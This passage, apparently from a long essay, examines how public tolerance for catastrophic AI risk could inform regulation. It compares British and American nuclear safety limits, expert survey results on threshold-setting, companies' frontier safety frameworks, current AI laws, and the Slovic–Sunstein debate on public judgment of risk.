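Learning and deliberation might affect people's limits on acceptable risk differently from their estimates of risk, because limits depend on values as well as facts. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear and poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures. That division is sensible, but none of these events asked participants what chance of catastrophe they would accept, before or after deliberating.

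An assembly on AI risk would need to record people's estimates of the risk separately from the limits they would accept. Suppose Ruth and Tom spend a weekend discussing AI and come to agree that the chance of catastrophe is 3%. Ruth would still accept only 0.1% and Tom would still accept 2%, so both now think the risk is too high and vote for a slowdown. If the assembly recorded only their votes, deliberation would appear to have ended their disagreement, although Tom's limit is still 20 times Ruth's.

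## Whether public tolerances can guide decisions on frontier AI

None of the deliberative events produced a public limit on catastrophic AI risk that a regulator could adopt. Nuclear regulators once faced a similar problem and chose numerical safety levels, even though many people dreaded the technology and there was no agreed figure for how safe it had to be.

### The British nuclear limits

British regulators treat the risk from a nuclear plant as unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it each year. They treat it as "broadly acceptable" if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

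Suppose 10,000 people near a plant each face a 1 in 50,000 annual risk of death from it, and a new filter would halve that risk. The filter would save one life every ten years on average. If a statistical life is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000 a year. A filter that costs £300,000 a year fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP could still require it, because the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit. An operator could reasonably refuse to pay £20 million a year.

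The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that the Health and Safety Executive also asked new stations to meet a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000. All three figures match everyday risks that the Executive listed in its report on tolerability.

| Yearly chance of death | Everyday risk in Britain | Meaning for nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accident | Maximum for existing stations |
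| 1 in 100,000 | Accident at work in the safest industries | Maximum for new stations |
| 1 in 1 million | Gas fire or explosion at home | Broadly acceptable below this level |

The Executive thought such comparisons showed which risks people accept for a personal benefit and which they ignore. This reasoning is close to Starr's method and has the same weaknesses.

### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved its safety goals in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the main principle was that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The risk of dying of cancer because of reactor operation was not to exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 1 in 500 Americans then died of cancer each year, so the goal allowed roughly a 1 in 500,000 chance of death a year.

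The NRC's safety goals had less force than the British limits. Travers (2001), then a senior NRC official, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the goals were not a regulation but influenced how the NRC judged whether existing plants needed safety improvements. Travers added that they grew out of recommendations by the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident.

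### What the public contributed to these numbers

The British limits began with a call for public involvement. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Many experts disagreed. Some thought the numbers were too difficult for most people, and others thought public discussion would only provoke objections to things that didn't really bother anyone.

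The Executive sided with Layfield, but it invited comments only after writing its document. Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, shows that 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments by July 1988. A second public inquiry, into a planned station at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely and broadly accepted it.

Public attitudes did affect the general approach. The Executive observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose, and that they may dread radiation because it can harm them without their noticing. These attitudes are a reason for strict limits, but it is the comparison with traffic that explains why the maximum is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 30,000.

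The American process was similar. An early NRC draft listed public understanding and confidence among its aims, and the NRC discussed the policy in many forums before approving it. But the NRC defined the goals by comparing nuclear power with other causes of death, and it also considered the risks of coal, the main competing source of electricity.

Public attitudes and everyday risks probably don't determine these limits precisely, because similar countries can have very different ones. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and the two publics are unlikely to differ that much in how cautious they are.

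### Applying nuclear limits to AI

Ruth's limit of 0.1% by 2100 comes to 1 in 74,000 a year, which falls in the British middle band. More surprisingly, the superforecasters' estimate of the danger from AI falls there too. If AI kills 600,000 people a year on average, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 13,000. That would be tolerable under the standard for existing reactors, as long as developers had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, but too high under the standard for new ones.

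The comparison is misleading because the 1 in 10,000 limit applies to each individual's risk, however many people die together. Many regulators therefore also set *societal* limits, which allow large accidents less often than small ones. If the British limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion could happen at most once in 80 billion years. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction alone, 0.38% by 2100, implies an annual risk about four million times higher.

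Neither calculation gives a sensible limit for AI, because nobody designed these rules for human extinction. But the calculations show that a regulator who applies a nuclear standard to AI still has to decide how much worse it is for people to die all at once than separately, a question that surveys and deliberation could help answer.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Frontier AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* rather than *risk thresholds*. A capability threshold requires extra safety measures once a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company was willing to accept.

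Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands. Suppose also that analysts estimate 20 people a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. The company works out which capabilities would raise the chance by that much, and requires stronger safeguards before any model reaches them.

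The public could help choose the limit on acceptable risk, but the capability threshold depends just as much on other estimates, such as how many people would attempt an attack. If 2,000 people a year would attempt one instead of 20, the same limit requires a threshold 100 times stricter.

A risk limit that regulators fix in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, until risk estimates improve, thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set these thresholds.

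### What experts think of public input

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should choose these limits and how. Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
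|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Academic and research institutions should provide input | 1.43 |
| The people most affected by the risks should provide input | 1.04 |
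| The public should provide input | 0.66 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on revealed preferences | −0.02 |

Experts supported input from the people most affected more strongly than input from the public. These groups differ when AI screens job applicants, but human extinction would kill everyone, so an expert who strongly supports consulting affected people should also support consulting the public about extinction risk.

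The low score for revealed preferences doesn't show what experts think of surveys, because an expert could reject evidence from everyday behaviour and still welcome a good survey of stated preferences.

The experts also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how risk thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They were neutral (0.00) on whether a company should be barred from deploying any system that exceeds a threshold.

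The project included a public consultation, but its 45 participants were not typical members of the public. They found the consultation on the OECD's AI website or through emails and LinkedIn, and at least three also took the expert survey. They recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues more often than any other source. Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

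### What companies have committed to

AI companies have given the public almost no say in setting their risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the developer consulted the public, or sought guidance from regulators, when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Eleven of the 12 scored 0% on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

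Google DeepMind scored 10% for writing that its thresholds draw on relevant research and information from industry forums. The score is generous, because neither is a public consultation.

The scores cover only what the companies promise in the documents. A company could have consulted the public without mentioning it, though that seems unlikely. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the review. The reviewers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the other developers.

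None of the 12 frameworks stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, though several described the severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

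OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves room to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that their own model would then add little risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that total risk could rise unnoticed if every company measures only what it adds. If ten successive releases each add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and each company treats the risk from earlier releases as part of the baseline, every company can call its own contribution small. The combined risk would still be about 1%, ten times Ruth's limit.

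Ziosi and colleagues list several related unsolved problems, including how to add up risks as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the erosion of trust, and whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often catastrophic failures may occur and applies the same limit to every manufacturer.

### What the law requires

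The main laws on frontier AI don't set an acceptable level of risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by severity, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it doesn't state what probability of such an incident is acceptable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write.

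The European Union asks for more. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to define criteria for accepting risks and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for problems such as dangerous abilities that tests miss and safeguards that users get around. But the code doesn't set a number for the criteria, and it lets companies express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

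These laws make a developer's choices easier to see and, to some extent, to enforce. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to keep its promises vague. Promising to keep the risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, for example, would be more likely to get it fined than promising to avoid "unacceptable" risk.

### Slovic, Sunstein and the case for public judgment

One argument for public input is that people should consent to catastrophic AI risk because everyone on Earth is exposed to it, and people normally have a say in the dangers that others impose on them. This argument doesn't assume that the public judges risks well, just as a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't depend on understanding it as well as the surgeon does.

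Paul Slovic makes a different argument: that public judgments contain values, such as fairness and concern for future generations, that experts' figures leave out.

Slovic also argues that even a death count involves a choice of values. American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 if we count deaths per ton, but more dangerous if we count them per miner. Mine owners and miners could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether safety had improved. A company might count the expected deaths per user of its AI, while people who don't use it would prefer to count deaths per person exposed.

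The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical of public demands. In 2002 he described *probability neglect*, in which people who feel strongly about a bad outcome focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

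If people react to the risk of extinction as they do to the risk of the shock, a survey could find that they demand almost the same precautions against a one-in-a-million risk as against a 1% risk. A government that followed these demands might spend heavily on tiny dangers and neglect larger ones, or block an AI that would have saved many more lives than it endangered. Sunstein therefore wants expert agencies to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on public fear. He thinks governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes.

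In 2006 Slovic, Dan Kahan and two colleagues replied that Sunstein too readily treats disagreements about values as errors. Suppose Ruth refuses to accept a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Sunstein might suspect that she is picturing the end of the world and ignoring the odds, while Slovic might suggest that she objects to a private company making the decision. Her refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Sunstein responded that many such disputes are about facts, and that people often change their minds when they learn more.

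The two sides are closer on AI than this exchange suggests. Sunstein has defended special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate reliably, which is a fair description of the risk from frontier AI. Slovic doesn't claim that lay people's probability estimates are accurate. Both could support asking the public how bad extinction would be and who may impose the risk, while leaving the probability to experts.

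Sunstein's worry about panic also fits the evidence on AI only partly. Probability neglect should make people too strict about small risks. But many survey respondents seem not to picture extinction vividly, since they rated it about as bad as everyday harms or didn't consider it uniquely bad until they read a reminder about the future. People who underestimate how bad extinction would be could accept more risk than they would on reflection, so a regulator can't correct for public error just by loosening whatever limit people ask for.

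The stronger objection to using public limits is that they could change depending on how the question is asked. The graduates' estimates about extinction changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands when the format and examples changed. If limits change even a hundredth as much, whoever writes the questionnaire would largely determine the law. A company or campaign group could also easily commission a survey that produced the number it wanted.

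### Uses that don't need an exact number

Governments could still use public tolerances to rule out extreme risks. Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe despite large benefits. Anyone who refuses a 1% risk should also refuse a 10% risk for the same benefits, so a government could reasonably conclude that at least half the population would reject a 10% risk. This inference assumes that people prefer less risk to more, which is much safer than assuming that their exact limits are accurate.

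Such a rule would matter if decision-makers believed the higher forecasts. If a regulator agreed with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that the risk is above 10%, it wouldn't need to know whether the public's limit was 0.01% or 1%, because the risk would be too high either way. But a regulator that put the risk at 0.05% would need to know, and current surveys can't provide the answer.

People can also rank what they care about without giving a number. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal randomly favoured either safety or innovation, control by government or by companies, and national or international rules. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

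People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44%, a gap roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and war.

These results are good evidence that people would usually choose safety if everything else were equal, but they don't show how much innovation people would give up for it. None of the three areas was human extinction. The results would help a regulator choose between two otherwise similar plans, but not decide whether a 0.1% lower risk is worth a five-year delay.

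A third possibility is to let public opinion decide who has the burden of proof, which can matter more than the risk limit when estimates are very uncertain. Suppose the legal limit is 0.1%, and the best evidence shows only that a new model's risk is between 0.01% and 1%. The company can release the model if the government has to prove it dangerous, but not if the company has to prove it safe.

The strong support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll suggests that most Americans would put the burden of proof on AI companies. But they may not want a standard of proof so strict that no company can meet it, and Quinnipiac didn't ask about this.

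Finally, people could **choose who decides**. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a system in which developers estimate the risks of their models, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has chosen in advance. They leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation.

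Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that describe how an AI model should behave. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but would lose access to federal contracts that require them.

The council would be better placed to set a limit on catastrophic risk than someone answering an online survey, though Frazier doesn't propose that it do so. It could question forecasters, compare its limit with the risks from other hazards and revise the limit as the evidence changed. However, a government agency would compile the council's training material with experts from government and industry, so the council would be open to the influence that Petit and Oleart describe in citizens' panels. Losing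 federal contracts would also be a weak deterrent for a company that expected to earn far more elsewhere.

People could choose who makes the decision instead of naming an acceptable probability, but that choice can be unstable too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control of AI to company control. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

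### Whose tolerance counts

The American nuclear safety goals covered individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. For an AI catastrophe, the equivalent area is the whole planet. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so an American regulator that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the expected deaths from human extinction. Even a perfect survey of Americans would not give the regulator the consent of anyone else.

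A global survey would probably give different results from an American or European one. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India and too weak in China to distinguish from chance. India and China would count heavily in a global survey because they have more than a third of the world's population. If Jones is right that poorer people should be more willing to take risks for economic growth, they would lose the most from a limit strict enough to suit Germans.

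Views also differ within countries. Highly educated people with high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators, regulators and company leaders mostly come from this group, so if they rely on their own sense of what is reasonable, they may overestimate how much risk the public would accept.

Even if everyone in the world voted on a limit, many people would face a higher risk than they were willing to accept. Suppose Ruth would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, Tom 2% and Maya 8%. In a series of majority votes, they would settle on Tom's limit, because two of the three would oppose anything higher and two would oppose anything lower. Ruth would then face 20 times the risk she was willing to accept.

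Majorities often impose risks on minorities. A town that votes for a chemical plant can pay the plant's neighbours, and those who still object can usually move. People who object to a risk of human extinction can't move away from it, and nobody could compensate them afterwards. The majority could pay them in advance, but they may not think money can make up for a threat to everyone they know.

Giving Ruth a veto would be unfair in a different way. Suppose Maya has a disease that advanced AI would probably cure within five years. If Ruth's objection delays the cure by ten years, Maya will die before it arrives. She would have as much reason as Ruth to complain of dying because of someone else's attitude to risk.

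The two complaints differ somewhat because the survivors can reverse a cautious policy that turns out to be a mistake, while extinction would also kill Maya and end any chance of correcting the error. That is an argument for requiring more than a bare majority before taking the risk, as many countries do for constitutional changes. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, the Australians in the SARA survey would not have authorised the 1% gamble, because half of them refused it.

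A supermajority rule would protect more people like Ruth, though not all of them. Another kind of protection is the fair-exchange principle described at the start, under which a risk is judged by whether the people exposed to it share in its benefits. Giving everyone access to AI's medical advances, or a share of the profits, would strengthen the case for imposing the risk on people who had voted against it, but most people currently have no assurance of either.

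Surveys cannot include future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction and might gain the most from advanced AI. Living people have to judge on their behalf, and may do so badly if they think about the long-term future only when surveyed about it. A regulator could ask respondents to imagine that they might be born in any century, but the answers would still come from people alive today who might benefit from taking the risk.
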